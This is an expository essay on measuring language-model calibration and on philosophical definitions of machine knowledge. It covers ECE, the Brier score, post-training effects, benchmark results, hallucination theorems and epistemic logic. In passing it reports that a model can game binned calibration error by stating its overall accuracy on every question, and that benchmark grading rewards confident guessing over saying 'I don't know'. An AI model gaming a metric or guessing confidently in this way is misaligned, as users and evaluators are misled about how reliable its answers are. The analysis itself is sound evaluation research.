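Let p be a model's confidence in an answer, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence x that it uses,

Pr(c = 1 | p = x) = x.

A test rarely includes enough answers at each exact level, so researchers usually group answers of similar confidence into *bins*, such as 80 to 90%. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

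ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc(Bₘ) and conf(Bₘ) are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. Averaged over N answers, it is

BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²,

and lower scores are better.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. The first says 60% every time. The second says 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0. The second is far more useful, because its user can rely on the confident answers and check the rest. Their Brier scores differ accordingly:

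- First model: (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24
- Second model: (45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² + 15 × 0.7² + 35 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.15

A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. If a model gives a group of answers the same confidence p, and a share a of them is right, their average squared error is a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p², which equals (p − a)² + a(1 − a). Now let group k contain a share wₖ of all the answers, and let ā be the overall accuracy. Averaging over the groups gives

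BS = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

The first term is miscalibration. The second is *resolution*, which increases as the groups differ more in accuracy and lowers the score. The third is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the fraction of answers that are right. The first model's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the second's is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports discrimination separately from calibration, using the AUC. Here the AUC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for the first model and 0.81 for the second. The AUC does not measure calibration, since adding five points to every confidence would not change it.

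The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual credence. If its credence is q and it reports p, its expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. For example, a model with a credence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9.

Binned calibration error lacks this property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push it towards zero by stating its overall accuracy on every question. Suppose the second model's credences were slightly too extreme, at 95% and 25%. Its calibration error would be 0.05 if it reported them honestly and 0 if it said 60% every time. The Brier score, for which lower is better, favours the honest reports, at 0.1525 compared with 0.24 for the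 constant 60%.

### Choices that change the result

A calibration figure depends on the questions and the procedure as well as the model. Suppose that the first model above, like the second, gets 45 of the 50 easier questions right and 15 of the 50 harder ones. It is calibrated over all 100 questions, but it would be underconfident by 30 percentage points if tested only on the easier half and overconfident by 30 if tested only on the harder half.

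The result also depends on which claim the confidence is about. A tester can ask how likely the model's chosen answer is to be right, how likely each option is to be right, or how likely the model is to answer correctly before it has tried. With four options per question, a quarter of the options are right, so a model that gives every option 25% has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

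Calibration error alone can mislead when comparing stated confidence with confidence read from token probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked models about all four options of each question in a standard multiple-choice test. For the base version of Google's small Gemma 3 4B, the calibration error was 0.46 when the model stated percentages and 0.02 by the P(True) method, which uses the probability of the token "True". But the Brier score for P(True) was 0.188, almost exactly what giving every option 25% would produce, so the model's confidence barely separated right options from wrong ones. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a similar calibration error by P(True), 0.03, but its Brier score was 0.099 because its confidence did separate them.

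Wide bins can hide errors. A third model might have the second model's confidences the wrong way round, with 30% on the questions it mostly gets right and 90% on those it mostly gets wrong. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 60%, so its calibration error is 0 with a single bin, but it is 0.6 with two. Very narrow bins may hold only a few answers each, and such bins will show a gap by chance even if the model is calibrated.

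Measured calibration also depends on how answers are graded. A program that compares strings may reject "JFK" because the answer key has "John F. Kennedy", which makes the model look overconfident. A grader that accepts plausible mistakes makes the model look better than it is. Grading also requires a rule for refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores a refusal on a four-option question as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that decline the hardest questions look better than they are.

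### Calibration before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the starting point for much of the current work. It tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. When questions had lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt, but it depended heavily on format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

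The models then estimated the probability that their own answers were correct, using the P(True) method. Without examples in the prompt, these estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 examples, they were reasonably calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of right answers as the target. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained predictor gave low probabilities for almost every passage, and its Brier score was 0.431. A predictor trained on several kinds of task, including that one,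 scored 0.108.

Later work confirms that post-training usually damages calibration. The table shows Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results for six open models, with confidence taken from the probabilities of the answer letters. "After" means the post-trained version in its normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
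| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Gemma 3 4B had a calibration error of 0.42, the same as a model that is certain of every answer and right 58% of the time. Asking the same model to state its confidence in each of the four options as a percentage didn't help, giving an error of 0.71. Since only one of the four options was correct, that implies an average confidence of about 96% in each option.

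*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models are calibrated. It measures confidence by counting answers, using another model to group those with the same meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. Suppose that on questions where this share is 70%, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its pretraining loss by making those answers a little less likely. If that correction is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it.

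The correction is easy only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. So the explanation predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It doesn't predict this for models that reason step by step first, since they can't easily foresee where the reasoning will lead, or for models that developers have trained further with a different aim. Tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters matched these predictions. The result partly answers Keeling and Street's objection that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. It explains why the frequency matches the model's accuracy, but that doesn't make the frequency a credence.

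Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers can do similar damage. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, and a measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

Kadavath and colleagues found that raising a post-trained model's temperature to 2.5 largely restored its calibration on three tests. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training aimed at calibration shifted a model's errors, so that most of the remaining ones came with low confidence.

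### How well calibrated recent models are

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The 2023 GPT-4 report did include them, and they showed good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

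Independent tests fill part of the gap. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. Some required spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated their confidence. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, answered each question once and also stated their confidence. The table shows five of the models and the volunteer. The last column is ā(1 − ā), the Brier score each would have received by stating their overall accuracy, ā, as their confidence on every question.

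| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score from a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

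The top three have nearly the same Brier score for different reasons. Much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score comes from getting more answers right. The volunteer made more mistakes but was better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was in between. Sonnet 4's stated confidence was slightly worse than reporting the same confidence for every answer, and Flash-Lite's was much worse.

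ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random and says 25%, which earns 0.1875. That comparison is misleading as a test of calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gets 60% right and always says so scores 0.24, which is worse than the random guesser, because it is much harder to be sure of being wrong when one is usually right.

Within a family, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Newer models didn't always score better, and Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Developers have since released stronger models than any in this test. The test also used only 200 questions in one format, with a single human for comparison, so it can't show how well calibrated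 language models are in ordinary use.

### Why a calibrated model must produce falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model with a certain kind of calibration must sometimes produce falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday and where, which nobody could work out from other facts. It makes these assumptions:

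- The training text consists of n documents, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each states at most one such fact, and everything they state is true.
- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts. The ratio of facts to falsehoods is at most e^(−s), where s is large.
- Given the training text, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other, or likely to appear more often.
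- The model writes without a prompt.

Let M be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by n. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of falsehoods ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

M matters because Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one that hasn't appeared. If a fifth of the training documents state facts found in no other document, about a fifth of new documents will state facts absent from the training data. To be calibrated, the model has to give at least roughly that much of its probability to statements that are absent from the training data. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false.

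With a million documents, M = 0.2, a million falsehoods for each fact and δ = 0.01, the last two terms are about 0.0003 and 0.006, so a perfectly calibrated model would produce falsehoods at least 19% of the time. If its miscalibration were 0.15, the guaranteed minimum would be only about 4%. Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose rate of falsehoods is no higher than M, so no theorem of this generality could set a much higher minimum.

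The theorem's title is easy to misread because "calibrated" refers to text. A model is calibrated over text if the statements it produces with a given probability appear with that probability, on average, in real documents. Calibration over answers, which the tests above measure, compares confidence in a claim with how often claims held with that confidence are true. Someone who doesn't know Kalai's birthday can be calibrated over answers by naming a date with 1 in 365 confidence, or can decline to answer. A model that replied in either way would not be calibrated over text if real documents usually state birthdays outright. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model with well-calibrated credences has to assert anything false.

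The theorem's assumptions also limit what it explains. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. It also does not explain invented references to books and articles, because most publications appear in many documents. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real documents, which state several related facts, might allow a lower rate of falsehoods than the simplified documents they assume.

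Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They stress that this applies only to base models. A program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated over text.

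### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining, so a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that declines when unsure. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

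They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one with a 70% chance expects to lose 0.2.

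This scoring can also test calibration without requiring the model to state a number. A tester can vary t and check whether the model answers when its chance of being right is above t and declines when it is below. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. It suits an interpretationist, who cares about what the model does with its confidence. Their argument about grading is based on incentives, and they don't test whether changing how popular tests are scored would make models guess less. Qwen3-8B became more overconfident when it was rewarded only for right answers, which fits their account but doesn't show how much of the problem comes from published tests.

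### From calibration to knowledge

Good calibration doesn't show that a model knows what it knows, or that its beliefs are justified. The first reason is that calibration is a property of a set of answers, while knowledge and justification are properties of particular beliefs. The second model in the example gives 90% confidence for 50 answers, of which 45 are right and 5 are wrong. Its calibration across those answers can't show that any one of them is well founded.

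Each answer also belongs to many sets, and the model may be calibrated on one set but not on another. An answer about Canberra, for example, can be grouped with answers about capitals, answers about Australia or answers to short questions. Calibration on every subset would require 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one, because some subsets contain only one answer.

A model can also be calibrated when it is only guessing. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which someone asks a model to name a composite number (a product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. About 74% of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picked one at random and stated 74% confidence would be calibrated even if it couldn't tell a composite number from a prime.

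Poor calibration doesn't rule out knowledge either. A timid student who gets every question right but always says 60% is badly calibrated, and may still know most of the answers. Changing a model's temperature can fix its calibration without changing which answer it ranks first or what evidence it has. If calibration were what separated knowledge from mere true belief, that change alone could give the model knowledge.

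Calibration gives a user a reason to trust a model's confidence on questions like those in the test. But it is a kind of track record, and Rathkopf (2026) warns in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that a good track record doesn't guarantee future reliability. The predictors trained on trivia, for example, failed on other tasks.

Another objection is that the stated numbers may not reflect the model's own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, observed in 2022 that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual".

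Copying a calibrated expert's confidence would only partly calibrate a model. If the expert is right on 80% of a set of questions and the model on 50%, the model would be overconfident by 30 points. To stay calibrated, it needs some information about which questions it gets wrong itself. Kadavath and colleagues looked for such information by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. The models may have mostly learned how hard a question is for anyone.

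Other evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence does not simply reflect what it represents internally about its accuracy. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models' activations encode well-calibrated information about whether their answers are right along one direction, and the confidence they state along another, almost at right angles to it. A model could still compute one from the other, so the angle alone doesn't prove that the two are unconnected.

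Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it is judging. Its confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when they presented an answer as the model's own than when they presented the same answer as the user's. In this test, at least, the extra confidence was mostly a mistake, since presenting the answers as the user's improved calibration. A model that knows a subject better than most users has some reason to trust its own answers more, but here the researchers presented every option as the model's own in turn, including the wrong ones, so the label was no evidence that an answer was right.

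## Defining knowledge with epistemic logic

The definition of knowledge in *epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge and belief, applies to one proposition at a time, unlike a calibration figure. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this definition in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Computer scientists later adapted it to machines, which makes it fairly easy to apply to a language model.

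### Knowledge as ruling out alternatives

Logicians call a complete way that things could be a *possible world*. On Hintikka's definition, an agent knows p if p is true in every possible world that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. If Kp stands for "the agent knows p", then

Kp is true in world w if and only if p is true in every world w′ that the agent can't distinguish from w.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can't see what is in the yard. A hen would cluck all the time, but a dog would make no sound. There are four possible worlds: the yard contains a hen and a dog, only a hen, only a dog, or neither. In fact it contains only a hen. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so she knows that there is one. Only one of them contains a dog, so she doesn't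 know whether there is a dog.

Logicians usually discuss this kind of knowledge through four axioms.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Kp → p | Whatever the agent knows is true. |
| Distribution | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | If the agent knows p and knows that p implies q, it knows q. |
| Positive introspection | Kp → KKp | If the agent knows p, it knows that it knows p. |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | If the agent doesn't know p, it knows that it doesn't. |

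All four axioms hold in Zoe's case. The truth axiom holds because the actual world is one of the worlds she can't rule out, so anything she knows is true there. Distribution holds because if p and "p implies q" are both true in all the worlds she can't rule out, q is true in them too. The introspection axioms hold because she would have the same knowledge in either of the two remaining worlds, so she knows that she knows about the hen and that she doesn't know about the dog. These axioms, together with a rule that the agent knows every logical truth, make up the system *S5*.

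Almost everyone accepts the truth axiom, but the introspection axioms are disputed. The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects positive introspection because people's observations are slightly inexact. Suppose someone can judge the size of a crowd only to within 100 people. She knows that there are more than 1,000 people only if there are more than 1,100, and she knows that she knows it only if there are more than 1,200. In a crowd of 1,150, she can know that there are more than 1,000 people without knowing that she knows it. Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection.

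The logic of belief differs from the logic of knowledge in one axiom. An agent believes p if p is true in every world that it considers possible, and the actual world needn't be one of them. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia considers possible only worlds in which it is, so the truth axiom fails for belief. Logicians replace it with a consistency axiom, ¬B(p ∧ ¬p), where B stands for "the agent believes". This axiom holds as long as the agent considers at least one world possible. The standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), uses this logic for belief and S5 for knowledge.

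If an agent believes everything it knows, combining the two logics has the odd consequence that the agent can never be wrong in believing that it knows something. Suppose it believes that it knows p, but doesn't know p. By negative introspection, it knows that it doesn't know p, so it believes that too. These two beliefs contradict each other, which the consistency axiom forbids. Yet people often wrongly believe that they know something, and a chatbot that insisted it knew Sydney was the capital of Australia would appear to be making the same mistake. Of the assumptions behind this result, negative introspection seems the best one to give up.

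### Knowledge that an observer ascribes

Engineers who design computer networks have long reasoned informally about what a machine knows. For example, once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its message arrived and can delete its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, made this way of talking precise. They describe a system by the set of its possible *runs*, which are complete histories of how it could operate. At each moment t of a run r, each processor i has a *view*, vᵢ(r, t), which can depend only on the state it started in and what it has observed since. Then

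i knows p at (r, t) if and only if p is true at every (r′, t′) for which vᵢ(r′, t′) = vᵢ(r, t).

This is Hintikka's definition with moments in runs as the possible worlds. The processor's view can be its entire history or only its current *local state*, in which case the processor can forget things.

An observer who understands the system ascribes this knowledge from outside. Halpern and Moses note that the processor needn't be aware of what it knows or do any computation to obtain that knowledge. The course notes *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* add that the processor needn't be able to answer questions using its knowledge.

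A language model's local state is most naturally defined as its weights and its context (the tokens so far), since these determine what it is likely to write next. If the software deletes the start of a long conversation to save space, the model loses any knowledge that depended on the deleted part.

Suppose a traveller asks a model whether tonight's flight to Lisbon is late, and the context contains only the question. The context is the same whether the flight is late or on time, so the model doesn't know which it is, even if it answers "late" and happens to be right. Training can't fix this. If the model answers "late" with probability 0.7 and "on time" with probability 0.3, it will be right 70% of the time when the flight is late and 30% of the time when it's on time. Training can change these figures, but their sum can't exceed 100%.

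Now suppose an accurate status report enters the context, showing "delayed" if the flight is late and "on time" if it isn't. The flight is late in every possible situation in which the model has the "delayed" report in its context. The model with that report therefore knows that the flight is late, even if it then answers "on time".

Whether the model knows that the flight is late depends on what "accurate" means. If the observer allows that the airline could post "delayed" by mistake, then the flight is on time in some situation with the same context, so the model doesn't know that it is late. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) showed that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend heavily on what the observer assumes about the system. An observer who allows for every conceivable error, including errors in the training text, must conclude that a model knows almost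 nothing about the world.

*Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) calls this strict kind of knowledge *infallible* and also defines a *fallible* kind. An agent has fallible knowledge of p if it has true evidence for p that none of its other evidence contradicts. On this definition, the model can know from a correct report that the flight is late, even though the airline sometimes makes mistakes. The model would lose this knowledge if it received a second report that wrongly showed the flight as on time.

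The definition also attributes knowledge to simple devices. An airport departure board displays different words when a flight is late, so under this definition the board knows the flight is late. An interpretationist or a representationalist would object that the board has no beliefs. The definition is more useful for showing what a model can't know, since a model can't reliably act on a difference that never reaches its weights or context.

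### Logical omniscience and unused information

The definition makes every agent *logically omniscient*, meaning that it knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows. A logical truth holds in all possible worlds, so it holds in all the worlds the agent can't rule out. The result doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence. Halpern and Moses point out that even processors whose view never changes know every fact that is true throughout the system. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, would therefore know every theorem of logic.

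By the same reasoning, an agent in epistemic logic knows every logical equivalent of what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem of omniscience. If a model answers one wording of a question correctly and an equivalent wording wrongly, epistemic logic implies that it knows the answer to both or to neither.

Hintikka acknowledged this difficulty, writing that a person may know p without knowing a consequence q because she "may fail to see that p entails q". His logic is easier to defend as an account of what a person's information implies than of what she could tell you.

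The definition also ignores whether the agent can compute or use what it knows. In the flight example, suppose the airline replaces the word "delayed" with a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes. The flight is late if the smaller prime ends in 3 and on time otherwise. The number determines whether the flight is late, so under the definition, a model with this number in its context knows that the flight is late, even though nobody has a practical way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer.

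### Awareness and algorithmic knowledge

Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes four ways to fix this problem. One of them, which Fagin and Halpern proposed in 1988, gives each agent a set of sentences that it is *aware* of. The agent knows p if p is in this set and is true in every world that the agent considers possible. Under this definition, a model that reads the status report doesn't automatically know that either the flight is late or some obscure theorem is true, because it may not be aware of that sentence.

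Requiring awareness doesn't solve the problem of the 600-digit number. The traveller has just asked whether the flight is late, so the model has come across the proposition and has the concepts needed to understand it. If that is enough for awareness, the model still counts as knowing that the flight is late. One could instead require that the model has worked out the answer, but then the definition of awareness has to settle most of what the definition of knowledge was supposed to settle.

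The logic doesn't determine which reading is right. Halpern and Pucella show that if an agent is allowed to consider no worlds possible, its awareness can be specified so that it knows exactly the sentences on any finite list. An agent that must consider at least one world possible can't know both p and not-p, but what it knows is otherwise only loosely constrained. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which having the information and being aware of the sentence are necessary but not sufficient for explicit knowledge. This definition avoids logical omniscience but keeps strong introspection.

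Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, proposed a repair based on computation. The agent has a procedure A that takes a sentence and the agent's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of p if A returns "Yes" for p. "No" means the agent doesn't know p, and "?" means the procedure can't determine whether the agent knows p.

For a language model, the procedure could be to ask "Is the flight late?" and count an answer of "late" as "Yes". The table compares the definitions in four cases where the flight is late, assuming that the airline's information is always accurate and that the traveller's question makes the model aware of the proposition.

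| Case | Hintikka's definition | With awareness | Algorithmic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report, and the model guesses "late" | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Knows |
| "Delayed" report, and the model answers "late" | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| "Delayed" report, and the model answers "on time" | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know |
| 600-digit number, and the model can't give an answer | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know |

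Algorithmic knowledge matches intuition better in the last two cases but counts the lucky guess as knowledge. One can exclude guesses by requiring the procedure to be *sound*, meaning that it returns "Yes" only if the agent also knows p on Hintikka's definition, and "No" only if the agent doesn't. The lucky guess then doesn't count as knowledge, because the model would have had the same context if the flight had been on time. But soundness covers every sentence and every situation, so one unfounded answer on any subject would make the whole procedure unsound. No current language model could meet this requirement, so a tester would have to apply it to one subject at a time.

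Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, extend algorithmic knowledge to procedures that use randomness and sometimes make mistakes. They treat the random draws as an extra input, so for any given series of draws the agent either has algorithmic knowledge of p or doesn't. If a model would answer "late" on 90% of draws, it has algorithmic knowledge with probability 0.9.

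A "Yes" from a procedure that can be wrong can be evidence for a proposition p, but even strong evidence may not make p probable. Suppose a procedure returns "Yes" for 95% of late flights and 5% of punctual ones. If 20% of flights are late, a "Yes" raises the probability that a flight is late to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83. If only 1% are late, the probability after a "Yes" is about 0.16.

What a model counts as knowing also depends on the procedure it uses to answer. A model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can reason step by step or run a program. This is reasonable if knowledge depends on what an agent can work out, but it means a claim about a model's knowledge should specify how much time and which tools the model had.

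### Handling the words "know" and "believe"

Knowing things is different from using the words "know" and "believe" correctly. A model could know that a flight is late and still misunderstand a sentence about what somebody else believes. A simple program could answer some questions about belief correctly by saying "Yes" whenever a question repeats the statement before it, without knowing anything about the subject.

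*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested how models handle these words. Its benchmark, *KaBLE*, has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from 1,000 statements, half true and half false. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The right answer is "Yes" whether or not X is true. Across 15 models, accuracy was 92.1% when X was true and 54.4% when it was false.

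A model that answers "No" because X is false treats belief as if it obeyed the truth axiom. That answer would be correct if the user had claimed to know X.

The journal version of the study covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release about it, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives these averages.

| | Models released before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later models |
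|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when a user's own belief is false ("I believe that…") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when another person's belief is false ("Mary believes that…") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better than the older ones at judging facts but nearly as bad at acknowledging a user's false beliefs. They had almost no trouble acknowledging Mary's false beliefs, which suggests that they can separate belief from truth but often don't when the believer is the user. The models often corrected the user's mistake instead of answering the question. That can be useful in a chatbot, but a model assisting a therapist, for example, needs to register what a patient believes.

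In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation on ten open models, using 18 phrases in place of "I believe". Accuracy was higher on true claims than on false ones by 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher on false claims. One would expect this reversal if the models were checking facts, because someone who doubts a false claim is right to doubt it.

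The figure for "vaguely remember" may overstate the problem. "Remember", like "know", arguably applies only to what is true. Nobody can remember that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it isn't. A model that answers "No" to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" when X is false may therefore be using the word correctly, even though the benchmark counts the answer as wrong.

Nguyen and Salim also examined a sample of the models' written reasoning. In about 43% of the sample, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, this reasoning led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other reasoning. Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction to the prompt that either forbade or required fact-checking. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with neither instruction, 80.7% when fact-checking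 was forbidden and 37.2% when it was required. They conclude that the models can do the task but often answer a different question.

Since the right answer is always "Yes", anything that made a model say "Yes" more often would also raise its score. Nguyen and Salim checked for this in a further experiment, which reduced the models' attention to the claim while they answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in confirming beliefs in false claims rose from 59% to 71%. When they asked the same model whether those claims were true, where the right answer was "No", accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. A general tendency to say "Yes" therefore can't explain most of the improvement in that model. The other nine models showed little or no clear benefit, and Nguyen and Salim did not test any of the leading closed models.

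## Five definitions of knowledge and how to test a model against each

Hintikka defines knowledge in terms of information, without reference to belief. Epistemologists more often start from belief and ask what turns it into knowledge. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions from epistemology, restated each as a condition on a language model M and a proposition p, and suggested how to test for it.

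| Definition | M knows p if and only if | Philosopher they cite |
|---|---|---|
| True belief with closure | p is true, M believes p and everything that follows from p, and M believes nothing that implies that p is false | Crispin Sartwell |
| Justified true belief | p is true, M believes p, and M (or its inference to p) is partly interpretable | Robert Nozick |
| Knowledge as basic | M includes p in its "knowledge bank" | Timothy Williamson |
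| Intellectual virtue | p is true, M believes p, and only truthfulness motivates what causes M to believe p | Linda Zagzebski |
| Predictive accuracy | M probably has closed true belief in p, and probably also in the relevant propositions that believing p commits it to | J. L. Austin |

### True belief and everything that follows

The usual test of what a model knows is a fill-in-the-blank sentence. Researchers turn a fact from a database into a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ___" and count the model as knowing the fact if it fills in the right word. Petroni and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. It checks only that p is true and that the model believes p, and a right answer in one wording is enough to pass. This fits the loose sense of "know", which requires only a right answer.

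Sartwell argued in the early 1990s that true belief is enough for knowledge in the strict sense too. *‘Knowledge is True Belief’ Rebutted* (Aikin, 2010) sets out Sartwell's case and replies to it. In one of Sartwell's examples, a parent keeps believing that a son is innocent of murder as the evidence against him grows. The son is innocent, and Sartwell says the parent knows it. Sartwell also poses a dilemma. If people value justification as a means to true belief, it is a test for knowledge and not a part of it, much as a thermometer reading is a test for fever. If they value it for its own sake, knowledge has two goals that can conflict, which Sartwell thinks makes the notion incoherent.

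Aikin answers that two goals can conflict without incoherence. A good sport has to play well and play by the rules, and good sports are rare because doing both is difficult. Friends may not challenge the parent's claim to know because they care only about the son's innocence, but a jury would ask for reasons. Sartwell's view also leaves little room for modesty, since anyone who accepts it must think she knows everything she believes. A chatbot that followed it would claim to know every answer it believed, however weak its grounds.

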